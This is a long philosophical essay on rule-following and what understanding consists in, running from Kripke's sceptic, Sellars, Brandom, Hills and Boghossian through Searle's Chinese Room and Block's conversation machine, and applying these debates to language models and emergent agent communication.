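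The machine can also break down. After years of wear, a gear might slip so that the machine shows 115 for 68 + 57. We say that it has malfunctioned and that it "really" computes addition because we already know that somebody built it to add. If an eccentric engineer had wanted a machine whose worn gear gives 115 at exactly this point, the same movement would be a success. Physics can explain why the gear slipped, but not whether the slip was an error, because an outcome is an error only relative to the function the machine is meant to compute. To identify that function, we have to go back to the designer's intentions, and the sceptic has asked what determines those.

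Wittgenstein had already remarked, in section 193, that we tend to treat a machine as a symbol of its own way of moving. We talk as though all its future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt.

One objection is that not every standard of malfunction comes from a designer. A heart that stops pumping has failed, though nobody designed it, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Reiland reports that Tyler Burge says something similar about the mind's most basic ways of representing the world. Selection may well explain why a frog's eye has a function, but it explains less well what counts as a mistake in a large sum. No ancestor's survival ever depended on a sum too long for anyone to read, so selection could not have favoured addition over a version of quus that differs from it only for such sums.

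### When a teacher credits a pupil with addition

If every candidate fails, it seems to follow that nobody ever means anything, which Kripke calls "insane and intolerable". He offers a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf. The solution is to accept that no fact about a person makes it true that he means addition, and to ask instead when people are entitled to say that he does and what use it is to say it.

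A teacher may say that a pupil means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with the community's often enough, especially for easy sums. His mistakes must also be of a familiar kind. If he writes 28 for 19 + 19, the teacher sees that he forgot to carry, so he seems to be following the same procedure as everyone else. If he writes 5 for 68 + 57, she will doubt that he is adding at all. Saying that he means addition amounts to counting him among the people whom others trust to add. Shoppers trust a grocer in this way when they ask for five apples, and they stop trusting him if his answers become bizarre.

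According to Kripke, nobody can find rule-following in an individual *considered* in isolation, whether or not that individual has company. We can still credit Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with following a rule by applying our own tests to him, and in doing so we take him into our community. Kripke does not claim that the sum of two numbers is by definition whatever most people say it is, since that would be a theory of dispositions again, applied to a whole community.

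The main objection is that the teacher's criterion is itself a rule. She may credit the pupil with addition only if his answers agree with ours. If there are no facts about which rule anyone is following, there is no fact about whether she follows this rule or one that requires agreement until next January and disagreement afterwards. Boghossian has pressed the point against two versions of the solution, one on which statements about meaning are all false but useful, and one on which they do not state facts at all. The objection is a serious problem for anyone who denies *all* facts about rules, but it does not affect the observation that teachers credit pupils with addition in roughly the way Kripke describes. George Wilson accordingly gives the solution a milder reading, on which there are facts about what people mean, but nobody fixes a standard in advance for every case, and what a word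 means gets settled over time.

### Attempts to answer the sceptic

Many philosophers think Kripke dismissed dispositions too quickly. Simon Blackburn points out that even a glass has endless dispositions. For example, it would break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before anyone got it there. Likewise, perhaps you would give the sum of two enormous numbers if your ordinary dispositions could operate on them. Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same sort of glass, whereas you would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. You would also beat Magnus Carlsen with such a brain, but nobody thinks this shows you could be world chess champion.

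Jared Warren's more recent account focuses on mistakes. He says that what a person means depends on the answers she keeps giving after checking and rechecking, in the great majority of normal situations, when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes. A pupil who forgets to carry when tired would then still count as meaning addition. Critics object that the appeal to normal situations is not enough to identify mistakes. Someone who meant quus but regularly answered 125 would be making mistakes in normal conditions, and Warren cannot rule this out without assuming that she means addition. Andrea Guardo asks why the dispositions that survive checking should fix the meaning when the others are just as real.

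Yamada instead thinks Kripke's objection about mistakes wrongly assumes that the relevant disposition must be a disposition to *conform* to the rule. A patient may be following the rule to take a pill every six hours but take one every five because her watch runs fast. She is disposed to take a pill when it seems to her that six hours have passed, and this disposition explains both her following the rule and her failing to conform to it. Yamada also concedes that nobody can follow the rule of addition for some sums, such as one whose numerals in small print would cover the Great Wall of China. In his view, understanding the general rule does not require being able to follow every instance of it. This seems the most promising of the three replies because it drops the unnecessary claim that people can follow the rule in every instance, but he still has to explain how a person's understanding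 extends to sums that she could never do.

Yamada argues that Kripke's demand for normativity is too strong. If someone who habitually checks her alarm clock every night forgets to do so, she fails to conform to her own rule, and the lapse is noteworthy in a way it would not be for someone without the habit. But she may have done nothing wrong. Following a rule makes it possible to succeed or fail, and Yamada sees no reason why it must also give a person a justification.

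John McDowell accepts much less of Kripke's account. He thinks Kripke mistakes the paradox in section 201 for Wittgenstein's own conclusion, when Wittgenstein raises it in order to reject the assumption behind it. The sceptic's argument depends on the assumption that whatever is in a person's mind must be interpreted before it can separate right answers from wrong ones. For McDowell, someone who has grown up in the custom of following signposts sees which way to go without first interpreting them, and understanding is like this. He offers no explanation of meaning in terms of anything simpler, and thinks none is needed. Kripke had briefly considered treating meaning addition by "plus" as a basic state of its own kind, but found this desperate and mysterious. The Encyclopedia points out that even without the demand for something that guides the speaker, it is still fair to ask what makes one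 standard of correctness the standard for "plus".

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984), also read section 201 as a rejection of the paradox. They hold that neither an interpretation nor a community is needed to connect the rule "+2" with the step from 1000 to 1002, because writing 1002 after 1000 is part of what we call "adding 2". Someone who doesn't know that this step is right does not yet know what the rule is. They also disagree with Kripke about the community. They think Wittgenstein called rule-following a practice to stress that it is a regular activity, which a solitary person could carry on. On this reading the pupil needs a standard that he can fall short of, but another person need not always apply it.

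Hannah Ginsborg looks for something between bare dispositions and full understanding. A child who has recited 2, 4, 6 as far as 40 may say "42" and feel that this is what *ought* to come next, without being able to say that she is adding two. According to Ginsborg, to mean something by a word, or to follow a rule like "+2", is to be disposed both to go on in a certain way and to take going on that way as appropriate. The sense of appropriateness is primitive because the child doesn't get it from a rule she already knows. Ginsborg intends it to distinguish the child from an automaton that prints the same numbers.

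Ginsborg's critics reply that the sceptic can reinterpret appropriateness too, by suggesting that the child takes things to be "quorrect", meaning correct until some future date but not afterwards. Ginsborg says that this one concept cannot be reinterpreted in this way, but Reiland thinks she needs to explain why more fully. Others object that a child who cannot give any reason for 42 is still going on blindly, however right it feels. This objection is more serious for someone who thinks understanding requires reasons than for someone who accepts section 219. Ginsborg's proposal would also be hard to use in practice to tell children from automata, because a machine could print "that's right" after each number.

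### What a finite test can show

If a pupil or a computer program answers a million addition questions correctly, the answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that agrees with addition up to the largest number in the test and gives 5 beyond it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies this argument to language models and concludes that a model's correct use of an expression near its training examples does not by itself justify expecting the same meaning far from them.

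No finite test can prove which rule a learner follows, because rival rules fit the same answers. The same is true of every generalisation from observed cases to unobserved ones, including the laws of physics. A sceptic about meaning makes the far stronger claim that there is no fact about which rule the learner follows. That claim depends on the whole of Kripke's argument, including his rejection of the view that the learner's dispositions settle which rule it is, and many people who accept the point about tests reject it.

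An examiner who thinks there is a fact about which rule a pupil is following can investigate it as she would other facts. She can test for the rival rules that real pupils adopt. A pupil who adds without carrying will correctly answer 37 to 23 + 14, and can get full marks on a test in which no column adds up to more than 9, but he will get 19 + 19 wrong. She can also try numbers much larger than any he has practised, and then prefer the simplest rule that fits all his answers. Simplicity is a reasonable guide for an examiner who accepts that there is a fact to discover, though it doesn't answer a sceptic who denies this.

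On the practice view, Amir's teacher can also look at how a learner responds to correction. A pupil who writes 1004, hears that he should have written 1002 and then continues 1004, 1006 has made a slip and recovered. Correcting the pupil in section 185 has no effect. Amir responds well to correction when he adds digits wrongly, so his teacher can credit him with the digit test. She has no such grounds for crediting him with the concept of divisibility, because he does not share the other uses that people make of "divisible by 3".

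### Whether calculating machines calculate

Whereas Kripke asks which function a machine computes, Wittgenstein asks in his posthumous *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* whether a calculating machine calculates at all. He imagines a machine that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when someone accidentally presses its keys or an animal walks over them. He doesn't say outright whether this is a calculation, but he goes on to say that the signs of mathematics must also have a use "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics. The numeral 500 means something because people use numerals to count sheep and pay bills, and without such uses the display shows only a pattern of marks.

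By this standard, the accidental machine's lack of feelings or inner life is irrelevant. A person drilled to produce numerals from other numerals, in a society that never counted or measured anything, would be in much the same position. Wittgenstein remarks that if calculating looks to us like the action of a machine, the human being doing the calculating is the machine.

Wittgenstein did not rule out machines in principle. In section 360 of the *Investigations*, he says that we say only of human beings, and what is like them, that they think. He presents this as a point about how we use the word, not as a discovery about machines. It leaves open how much, and in which respects, a machine would have to resemble a human being.

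### Artificial systems and the practice of correction

Two papers from 2026 draw opposite conclusions from Wittgenstein about artificial systems. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that language models stand outside the practices that make rule-following possible. The person using a model decides whether its output is correct, people answer for the consequences, and the output counts for something only if somebody takes it up. Fenoglio draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as scorekeeping, in which people keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. In Fenoglio's view, only the human keeps score, because people can judge a model's answer to be wrong but the model has made no commitment that it could fail to honour.

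He holds that this is true however capable the model becomes. His criterion is having a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction a participant, who then bears the consequences. He acknowledges that no behaviour could show that a system has such a position. He regards the shared conventions that language models settle on when they interact as stable patterns, which become norms only if people eventually treat them as norms. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a place in the practice.

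Fenoglio appeals to Kripke's conclusion that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as correct. But Kripke's argument also applies to people, so it cannot be what separates them from models. A model that usually adds correctly and makes recognisable mistakes would also do rather well on the test that Kripke's teacher uses. The difference therefore has to come from the claim that models bear no responsibility, which is plausible for the systems people use today. But young children also bear very little responsibility, and they come to bear more partly because adults correct them and expect them to do better. If this is how anyone enters the practice, then entering it depends partly on how people decide to treat the newcomer.

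Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, make the case for admitting artificial systems, though the systems they study are far simpler than language models. They trained pairs of software agents by rewarding success at a cooperative task. Each agent needed to know its partner's state but could see only its own. At each step, it could send one of seven initially meaningless tokens. After training, agents in one version of the experiment identified their partner's state 86% of the time on a noisy channel, compared with 33% without communication.

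Wu and Xiao argue that the agents' signalling meets the criteria for what Wittgenstein calls a language game, an activity in which words have a use. The agents use the tokens regularly, as part of a joint activity, and with a public standard of correctness, since a wrongly used token misleads the partner and loses them the reward. Wittgenstein argued against a language for purely private sensations on the grounds that a speaker could not tell a correct use of a word from one that merely seemed correct. The tokens stand for states that only the sender can see, but the partner's success or failure provides a check on their use. Wu and Xiao leave open whether the agents follow a rule or merely act in accord with it, which they say depends on one's philosophical commitments.

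The agents also show something that looks a little like self-correction. In the main version, each agent received an echo of the token it had just sent. When the researchers altered the echo early in a run, the agent became about 14 percentage points more likely to send another token at the next step. In a related test, they replaced the token itself on its way to the partner, so the echo reported the replacement. A person would normally repeat what she had meant to say. When the agents sent another token, it was the one they had originally chosen only 5% of the time and the replacement 39% of the time. In a variant where the sender's state had changed in the meantime, the agents nearly always sent the token they would have sent without the disturbance, so they were not simply copying the echo. Their next message did tend to help the partner.

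The reward therefore meets part of section 202's requirement, because it separates using a token successfully from merely being disposed to use it. Fenoglio would answer that the researchers decided what to reward, and that neither agent holds the other to a standard. An experiment closer to Wittgenstein's classroom would let one agent reject another's use of a token, and would test whether the second agent then changed how it used that token, both in the same situation and in new ones.

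## The view that understanding requires giving reasons

If a classmate insists that 4,728 is not divisible by 3, Amir can add the digits again, but he has no other reason to give. Some philosophers think this is why he lacks the concept. In their view, grasping a concept means being able to reason with it, so however many new cases a learner gets right, he must also know what counts as a reason for applying the concept and what follows from applying it.

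### Learning a first language

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars laid the groundwork for this view in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). He argued that nobody could learn a first language by learning to obey its rules, the plausible account of language learning that he began with.

Suppose a rule of English tells speakers to call a thing "red" only if it is red. Obeying a rule, in Sellars's sense, means intending to do what it requires, so a child must understand the rule before she can obey it. Because the rule is about the word "red", she must already know a metalanguage, meaning a language for talking about English words, to understand it. But if learning any language means learning to obey its rules, she must have learnt the metalanguage that way too. She would have needed another language to understand its rules, and so on without end, so she could never start learning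 a language. Ryle's regress about consulting principles has a similar structure.

The regress stops if the child only has to conform to the rules, since she can do this without having heard of them. Sellars thought this requirement was too weak, because a person can meet it by accident. A toddler who happens to push a bishop along a diagonal has made a legal move, but she isn't playing chess.

Sellars's own solution starts from bees. A bee that returns from a clover field turns and wiggles in a pattern, and other bees that follow the dance find the clover. Natural selection explains why each wiggle fits the dance, and the bee need not have the whole dance in mind and intend to perform it. Colonies whose bees moved in this pattern found more food, so bees today make each movement because of its place in the pattern. Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour. He later defined it, in a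 passage quoted in Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, as behaviour that fits a pattern because something has selectively reinforced the tendency to produce it, and not because anyone producing it intends it to.

In children, training takes the place of natural selection. Parents encourage a child who says "red" in front of a ripe tomato and discourage her from saying it in front of a lettuce. She comes to use the word as she does *because of* the pattern, although she knows nothing about it.

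Sellars thought that a child has to learn several kinds of step in this way. She learns to go from seeing a tomato to saying "that's red", from saying "that's red" to saying "that's coloured", and from saying "I'll pick it up now" to picking it up. The second step, from one sentence to another, is an inference or will become one. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars does not clearly explain what these steps are. The complaint is fair, because reciting the alphabet also involves going from one trained sound to the next, but it isn't reasoning.

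### Playing the game and talking about its rules

A speaker starts with pattern-governed behaviour. Sellars said that someone who obeys rules plays two games at once, the original game and a second one in which people state and discuss the rules of the first. A chess player moves her bishop diagonally, but she can also say that bishops move diagonally, object when her opponent moves one straight ahead, and take back her own move if she carelessly does the same. The regress does not return, because she can learn to talk about the rules as she learnt to play, through training, without first obeying rules for talking about rules.

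Amir obeys the rule "add the digits" in this full sense, because he can state it if asked and can tell a classmate that she has left out a digit. For "divisible by 3" he plays only a fragment of the first game. He has learnt to go from a digit sum to the words "divisible by 3", but he can't draw any further conclusions from them.

In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), Sellars explained how a rule can apply to a learner who does not understand it. Some rules state what someone ought to do, such as "signal before you turn". Others state how things ought to be, such as "the clock ought to strike on the quarter hour". A clock cannot obey a rule, but this rule implies that whoever looks after the clock ought to keep it striking on time. Similarly, a child ought to be disposed to say "red" when she sees something red and someone asks about its colour. She can satisfy this rule without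 grasping it, provided that her parents grasp it and train her, as they ought to. Later she can apply the rule to other people and to herself.

This explains how children learn a language that adults already speak. It explains less well how people came to have the first language, when no trainers already grasped the rules.

### The parrot that says "that's red"

Robert Brandom built these ideas into a general theory of meaning in *Making It Explicit* (1994). His best-known illustration is a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot might do as well as any person on a test with coloured cards. Brandom points out that reliable responses are very common in nature. Iron responds to damp air by rusting, for example, and we do not conclude that it has the concept of dampness.

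Unlike the parrot, the person with the cards can reason with her answer. She takes "that's red" to imply that the card is coloured. She would give it up if she became convinced that the card was green all over, and she would accept "it's scarlet" as a reason for saying it. The parrot neither infers "that's red" from anything nor infers anything from it. Brandom's lecture *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* (2025) describes the content of a declarative sentence as the role it plays as a premise and a conclusion. By that standard, the squawk has no content for the parrot.

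It follows that nobody can have only one concept. A learner who has the concept of red must also have others that it connects with, such as coloured and green.

Brandom explains these connections in terms of speakers' commitments and entitlements. Saying that the card is red commits the speaker to its being coloured, whether or not she has thought about it. Others may ask whether she is entitled to the claim, and she can reply by giving reasons. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "it is red all over" and "it is green all over".

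The same tests work for arithmetic. Someone who grasps divisibility can infer that 4,728 is divisible by 3 from its being divisible by 12. She can then infer that 9,456, which is twice 4,728, is also divisible by 3, and that 4,729 is not. She also sees that it would be a contradiction to say that 4,728 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Amir can make these inferences only by adding digits each time. He may notice that shuffling the digits doesn't change the answer, so he is better off than the parrot. But that inference is about passing the digit test, which is arguably the only concept he has here.

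A defender of the ability view could accept all of this, since making inferences is an ability an examiner can test for. So far, Brandom has only specified which abilities to look for. The two views differ over a parrot that has been trained further, to say "That's coloured" after "That's red" and to screech when it hears "That's green". The parrot now makes the right transitions, but they could simply be more tricks. Brandom would say that it still does not treat any transition as correct or incorrect, or take responsibility for what it has said. A person who says that a card is red and then that it is green has contradicted herself, and owes her listeners an explanation or a retraction.

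### Understanding why the test works

The philosopher Alison Hills has given a more exact account of a closely related achievement, which is understanding *why* something is so. She developed it first for morality and then, in *Understanding Why* (2016), more generally. Suppose that *q* explains *p*, and that *q′* explains *p′* in a similar way. Someone who understands why *p* can, in the right circumstances:

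- follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
- explain why *p* in her own words;
- conclude *p* from *q*;
- conclude *p′* from *q′*;
- give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
- give *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*.

For the digit test, let *p* be the fact that adding the digits tests for divisibility by 3, and *q* the fact that 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of 3. A good choice for *p′* is that adding the digits in base eight tests for divisibility by 7. There *q′* is the fact that eight, sixty-four and the higher powers of eight are each one more than a multiple of 7. (In base eight, the numeral 25 stands for twenty-one, and 2 + 5 is 7.)

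Maya has memorised her list and has no explanation to give. Dina can state the procedure, and if asked why 4,728 is divisible by 3, she may say "because its digits add up to 21". That is a good reason to believe it, but it doesn't explain why a number's digits are related to its divisibility, so Dina gets no further with *p* than Amir does. Tess has all six abilities. She may never have worked in base eight, but her explanation for base ten needs only small changes to cover it.

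Hills's list also applies to the version of Amir who has learnt Tess's proof by heart. He can produce *q* when someone asks about *p*, but he will struggle to put the proof in his own words and will probably be unable to adapt it to base eight. Being able to *follow* an explanation is the least demanding ability on the list. Even Maya might follow each step as Tess explains the proof, but be unable to reconstruct it an hour later.

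Hills and Brandom set different standards. A shopkeeper might constantly divide sweets among children, reason correctly about what will be left over, and use the digit test without knowing why it works. She would meet Brandom's standard for grasping divisibility by 3, but not Hills's standard for understanding why the test works.

Paulina Sliwa holds that people understand why something is so if, and only if, they know enough about why it is so. Palmira argues in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* that such knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Suppose a teacher tells Amir that the digit-sum test for divisibility by 3 works because each power of ten is one more than a multiple of 3. He believes her, and since she is reliable he seems to know why the test works, but he can do nothing with the information. Sliwa could reply that he knows too little, and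 that he would understand if he also knew how to add up the leftovers from each digit. This is plausible only if he can use each new fact. Learning more facts does not guarantee that he can, as shown by Lewis Carroll's pupil, who accepted every premise and still could not draw the conclusion.

### Boghossian's regress

Paul Boghossian's work gives the reasons view some support but also raises its most serious difficulty. *Blind Rule-Following* (Boghossian, 2012) says that to follow a rule, a person must have the rule as their reason for acting. If a scientist programmed a man's brain so that he answered every email at once, like a zombie, the man would not be following the rule to answer emails at once, even though the scientist had that rule in mind.

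Boghossian gives four conditions for following a rule. The person has accepted the rule. He acts correctly, relative to his acceptance, if he does what the rule requires in the circumstances it covers. His acceptance explains his action. It also rationalises the action, which means that the action makes sense given the rule. An action can make sense without being justified. A roulette player who believes that black is due after a long run of reds is following a bad rule, but betting on black makes sense given that rule. Boghossian thinks a calculator that adds meets every condition except rationalisation, because its programming explains its answers but it doesn't act for reasons.

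Crispin Wright holds that people accept a rule by forming a general intention and then acting on it. Boghossian agrees that this describes the email rule well. But a general intention is not about the email that has just arrived, so the person still has to reach a new intention to answer that email now. Boghossian (2018) calls this practical inference, which is reasoning with intentions and beliefs together. If inferring also means acting on a general intention, then each further inference needs a further intention, which starts the regress that Reiland describes.

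In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Rules* (2008), Boghossian distinguishes this regress from Kripke's problem. We could answer Kripke by granting that people's intentions have definite contents, including contents that cover infinitely many cases. The regress would remain, because it concerns how a person gets from a general content to a particular act. Boghossian thinks it is incoherent to conclude that nobody follows rules, so in his view we still need to make sense of rule-following, even though we are unable to.

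If the regress is genuine, nobody can have a prior intention as a reason for every step she takes, so requiring this for understanding would imply that nobody understands anything. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* defends the intention view with a game-theoretic account of what sentences mean. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, accepts that explanation has to stop somewhere. We may be able to define some terms and use the definitions as formulas, but the definitions must eventually rely on basic rules that we follow without being able to define them, perhaps including those for judging that something is smooth or crimson.

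Sellars and Brandom can accept this, because they never required an intention behind every step. On Sellars's account, the most basic inferences are pattern-governed, and people learn to make them before they can say anything about them. Brandom adds that speakers are usually entitled to their claims and inferences until somebody raises a good objection. The shopkeeper goes straight from "there are 4,728 sweets" to "three children can share them equally", and has to give a reason only if a child objects.

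Boghossian could object that training causes the shopkeeper to draw the conclusion without making the rule her reason for drawing it. I doubt Brandom can answer this objection by looking at the inference alone.

Unlike a drilled pupil, she can defend the inference, notice when it fails, and take it back if she has miscounted the sweets.

### Infants and animals

Infants sort objects and dogs recognise their owners, but neither can give reasons. If having a concept requires being able to give reasons, it seems to follow that infants and animals have no concepts, which many people find hard to believe.

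Brandom largely accepts the conclusion and tries to make it less shocking. He distinguishes sentience, which is animals' awareness of their surroundings, from sapience, the capacity to understand concepts and use them in reasoning. A dog, unlike a thermostat, is aware of things and acts flexibly to get what it needs. Brandom denies only that it has the kind of understanding people have when they make claims. Part of the dispute is therefore verbal, since another philosopher could call the dog's abilities "concepts" and agree with Brandom about everything the dog can do.

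A second reply weakens the requirement from stating reasons to acting on them. According to an ancient story, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a hunting dog that came to a place where three roads met, sniffed at two of them, found no scent and ran down the third without sniffing. If a real dog did this reliably, and its trainer could rule out simpler explanations, it would be using the lack of scent on two roads as a reason to take the third, without stating that reason. Adults, too, can sometimes recognise the right explanation among several but cannot produce it themselves.

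Infants present a different problem because they do come to give reasons, but with no clear starting point. Sellars's account fits this gradual development well. Adults treat a child's early words as claims before she can defend them, and she gradually learns to infer, object and retract. Because having one concept requires having others, she acquires concepts gradually too. On the most defensible version of the view, a learner must therefore be able to use a concept in reasoning, and the reasons she gives aloud are the usual evidence that she can.

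### Language models that give reasons

Language models produce reasons fluently. A current model asked about 4,728 can give Tess's proof, adapt it to base eight and answer objections. A model trained only on text can infer "that's coloured" from "that's red" but has never responded to anything red, so in one respect it is the opposite of Brandom's parrot. Some people take this to show that its words are not connected to the world. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) replies that this problem arises for natural language only if one assumes a questionable theory of meaning. The problem also matters less for divisibility, because nobody learns to recognise divisibility by colour or shape.

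Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, uses Brandom's theory to argue, in support of another article, that language models conform to rules but do not follow them. He draws on Brandom's criticism of "regularism", the attempt to explain following a rule purely as behaving regularly. Brandom objects that this account cannot distinguish someone who is bound by a rule from someone whose behaviour happens to fit it. Sambrotta thinks that a model's behaviour, however sophisticated, fits rules without the model being bound by them.

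Sambrotta's main argument compares how models and children learn. Adults who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something she must answer for. Engineers, by contrast, adjust a model to reproduce statistical patterns in text. Sambrotta says that fine-tuning on human feedback adds some correction, but that the model still learns which words tend to go together rather than which claims support one another.

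He draws the same conclusion about assertion. A model is not asserting things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does, because in ordinary use no one clearly takes responsibility for what it produces. He thinks it also differs from a young child who partly grasps what asserting involves, because it responds to statistical norms and not at all to norms of inference. He prefers to say that users engage in a kind of make-believe, treating the output as if a responsible speaker had asserted it. He calls the results "degenerate speech acts".

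The comparison with children is less decisive than Sambrotta suggests. In one common form of fine-tuning, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes the kinds they prefer more likely. This is close to what Sellars meant by selective reinforcement, so by his standards the model's behaviour may be pattern-governed, as a child's is at first, and not just accidental conformity to rules. Sambrotta can reply that the child goes on to discuss and apply the rules herself. But whether a model does so too has to be judged by what it can do after training. Calling its training statistical does not show that it can't, just as describing changes in a child's brain would not show that she cannot reason.

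Piwek (2024), writing about whether language models can count as speakers, quotes the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that most of the reasons people give are rationalisations made up afterwards. If they are right, composing its reasons after its answer does not by itself distinguish a model from people. Brandom's standard can allow for this, because a speaker may defend a claim with reasons that did not lead her to it, as long as she then stands by them.

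Not all philosophers who start from Brandom's ideas agree with Sambrotta. He cites Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which proposes an inferentialist approach to language models that allows that a system might have conceptual understanding without being sentient. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. They also deny that relations between concepts are enough to give the outputs meaning, even if a model's inferences are flawless.

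Sambrotta says that behaviour alone cannot show that a system understands. He would change his verdict on a system that could undertake commitments, had a recognised standing in the practice of giving reasons and could be held accountable there. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether a model's earlier claims constrain its later ones. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried this with one short answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He treated the answer as a set of commitments, then pressed the model to use more morally loaded vocabulary and stipulated an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. One answer is very little evidence, but the method could be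 used on a much larger scale.

A more demanding experiment could use the sweets. A model is told that there are 4,728 of them and concludes that two, three or six children could share them equally. The experimenter then says that two sweets are missing. The model should withdraw its claims about three and six children but keep the one about two, since 4,726 is even but not divisible by 3. It should do this without a separate prompt for each claim. The experiment should also test whether the model uses the corrected claims when it later has to pack the bags, since models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it. If the experimenter insists that the model is wrong without giving a reason, the model should not change its answer.

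Consistent success in many subjects, including some with newly invented concepts, would be strong evidence against the claim that models only reproduce the surface of reasoning. It would not show that a model is accountable for what it says. For that, people would need to keep track of a model's claims from one conversation to the next and let its mistakes change what they accept from it. Someone could still deny that a model with perfect results follows rules, on the grounds that people do not do this, but that would be an objection to how people treat the model, not to how well it reasons.

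## The view that understanding depends on how the behaviour is produced

According to the fourth position, whether a learner understands depends on what produces the learner's answers. Two pupils might give the same answers to every question anyone could ask, yet differ in understanding because different processes produced those answers. This could not happen if understanding were an ability shown in performance. Nobody has met two real learners who would behave alike in every possible situation, so arguments for the fourth position usually begin with imaginary cases. The best known come from the American philosophers John Searle and Ned Block.

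### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses a rule book in English to match the symbols, by their shapes alone, with other Chinese symbols to pass back. He does not know that the sheets contain a story and questions about it, or that he is sending out answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

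Searle says he would not understand a word of the story. If the people outside also sent him questions in English, he would answer those equally well, but he would understand them.

Searle argued against the claim that a computer can understand stories just by running the right program. Some researchers made this claim about programs that could process a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and then answer "no" when asked whether he ate it. In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle does by hand everything a computer does when it runs such a program. He argues that if he can run the program without understanding Chinese, so can the computer.

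The usual objection, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the symbols and his scratch paper. The whole system might understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't, just as a person can understand it without any single brain cell doing so.

Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rule book and does all the working in his head, so that he can leave the room and still answer questions. The man now contains the whole system, but he still doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

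This answer assumes that if something inside the man understands Chinese, the man must understand it too. A defender of the systems reply can reject that. People are unaware of much that their brains do, such as working out distances from small differences between what the two eyes see. Perhaps the man now has two sets of abilities that barely connect, so that he can discuss the weather in Chinese and in English but cannot translate between them. Searle would insist that the Chinese set is only symbol shuffling, but that assumes the point in dispute.

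We also have reason to distrust our sense of what the man would understand, because we have no experience of anyone following rules on the scale required. A short answer from a large language model can take more than a trillion multiplications, and someone who did one a second would need about 32,000 years to do a trillion.

The man in the room is like Amir, except that Amir reveals his lack of understanding when a question changes form, whereas Searle stipulates that the man never does.

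The rule book in Searle's argument could contain any program, however well organised. If the argument works, it therefore refutes both the view that understanding consists in giving the right answers and the view that it consists in running the right program. Searle thought that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, which a program does not have merely by being a program. Many people agree with him that how behaviour is produced matters, but think the right kind of processing would be enough, whatever carried it out.

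### Block's conversation machine

Block's example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) favours the view that the kind of processing matters. It uses Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers who write out and store every conversation in which one side responds sensibly.

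Each time the judge types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends back the next line. It continues like this for an hour, and no judge can tell it from a person. Block compares its intelligence to a toaster's, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

An obvious objection is that such a list could not physically exist. If the judge always has a thousand sensible remarks to choose from, there are 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of thirty remarks. The machine needs a stored reply for each, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

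Block answered that his machine only has to be conceivable, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, then the machine would be intelligent if it existed, and whether anyone could build it is irrelevant. This is a fair answer to a definition, but a defender of the ability view can still say that the machine lacks the ability because it runs out of responses after an hour. Block could reply that people cannot talk for ever either.

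The size of the list matters more to someone who is testing a real system. If no real system could use a list to hold a long and varied conversation, then a system that holds such a conversation must be doing something else, though the test doesn't show what.

Some sceptics suggest that language models are approximations to Block's machine. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that this is not literally true. Models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful sceptic says that models succeed only on questions fairly similar to ones in that data. Millière and Buckner take this possibility seriously, since small changes in wording can make a model fail. They reject the quicker argument that a model trained to predict the next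 word can only predict words, because the goal of the training is not a full description of what the trained system does.

### Looking for a model inside the system

Chen and colleagues call an account of understanding *model-based* if it defines understanding by what is inside a system, such as its representations or algorithms. Researchers often look for a "world model", whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the real thing do. A world model of an epidemic, for example, would preserve facts about who is near whom and who can infect whom. On a model-based account, EQUATION, which uses a formula, understands falling objects better than LOOK-UP, which uses a table, even where both programs give identical answers.

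Model-based accounts also allow depths of understanding to be compared. On one view, which Chen and colleagues trace to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model is deeper if its principles are more basic. Newton's laws of motion are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary orbits because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. In the same way, Tess's explanation of the digit test is deeper than the test itself, because she can use it to derive both that test and the test for 9.

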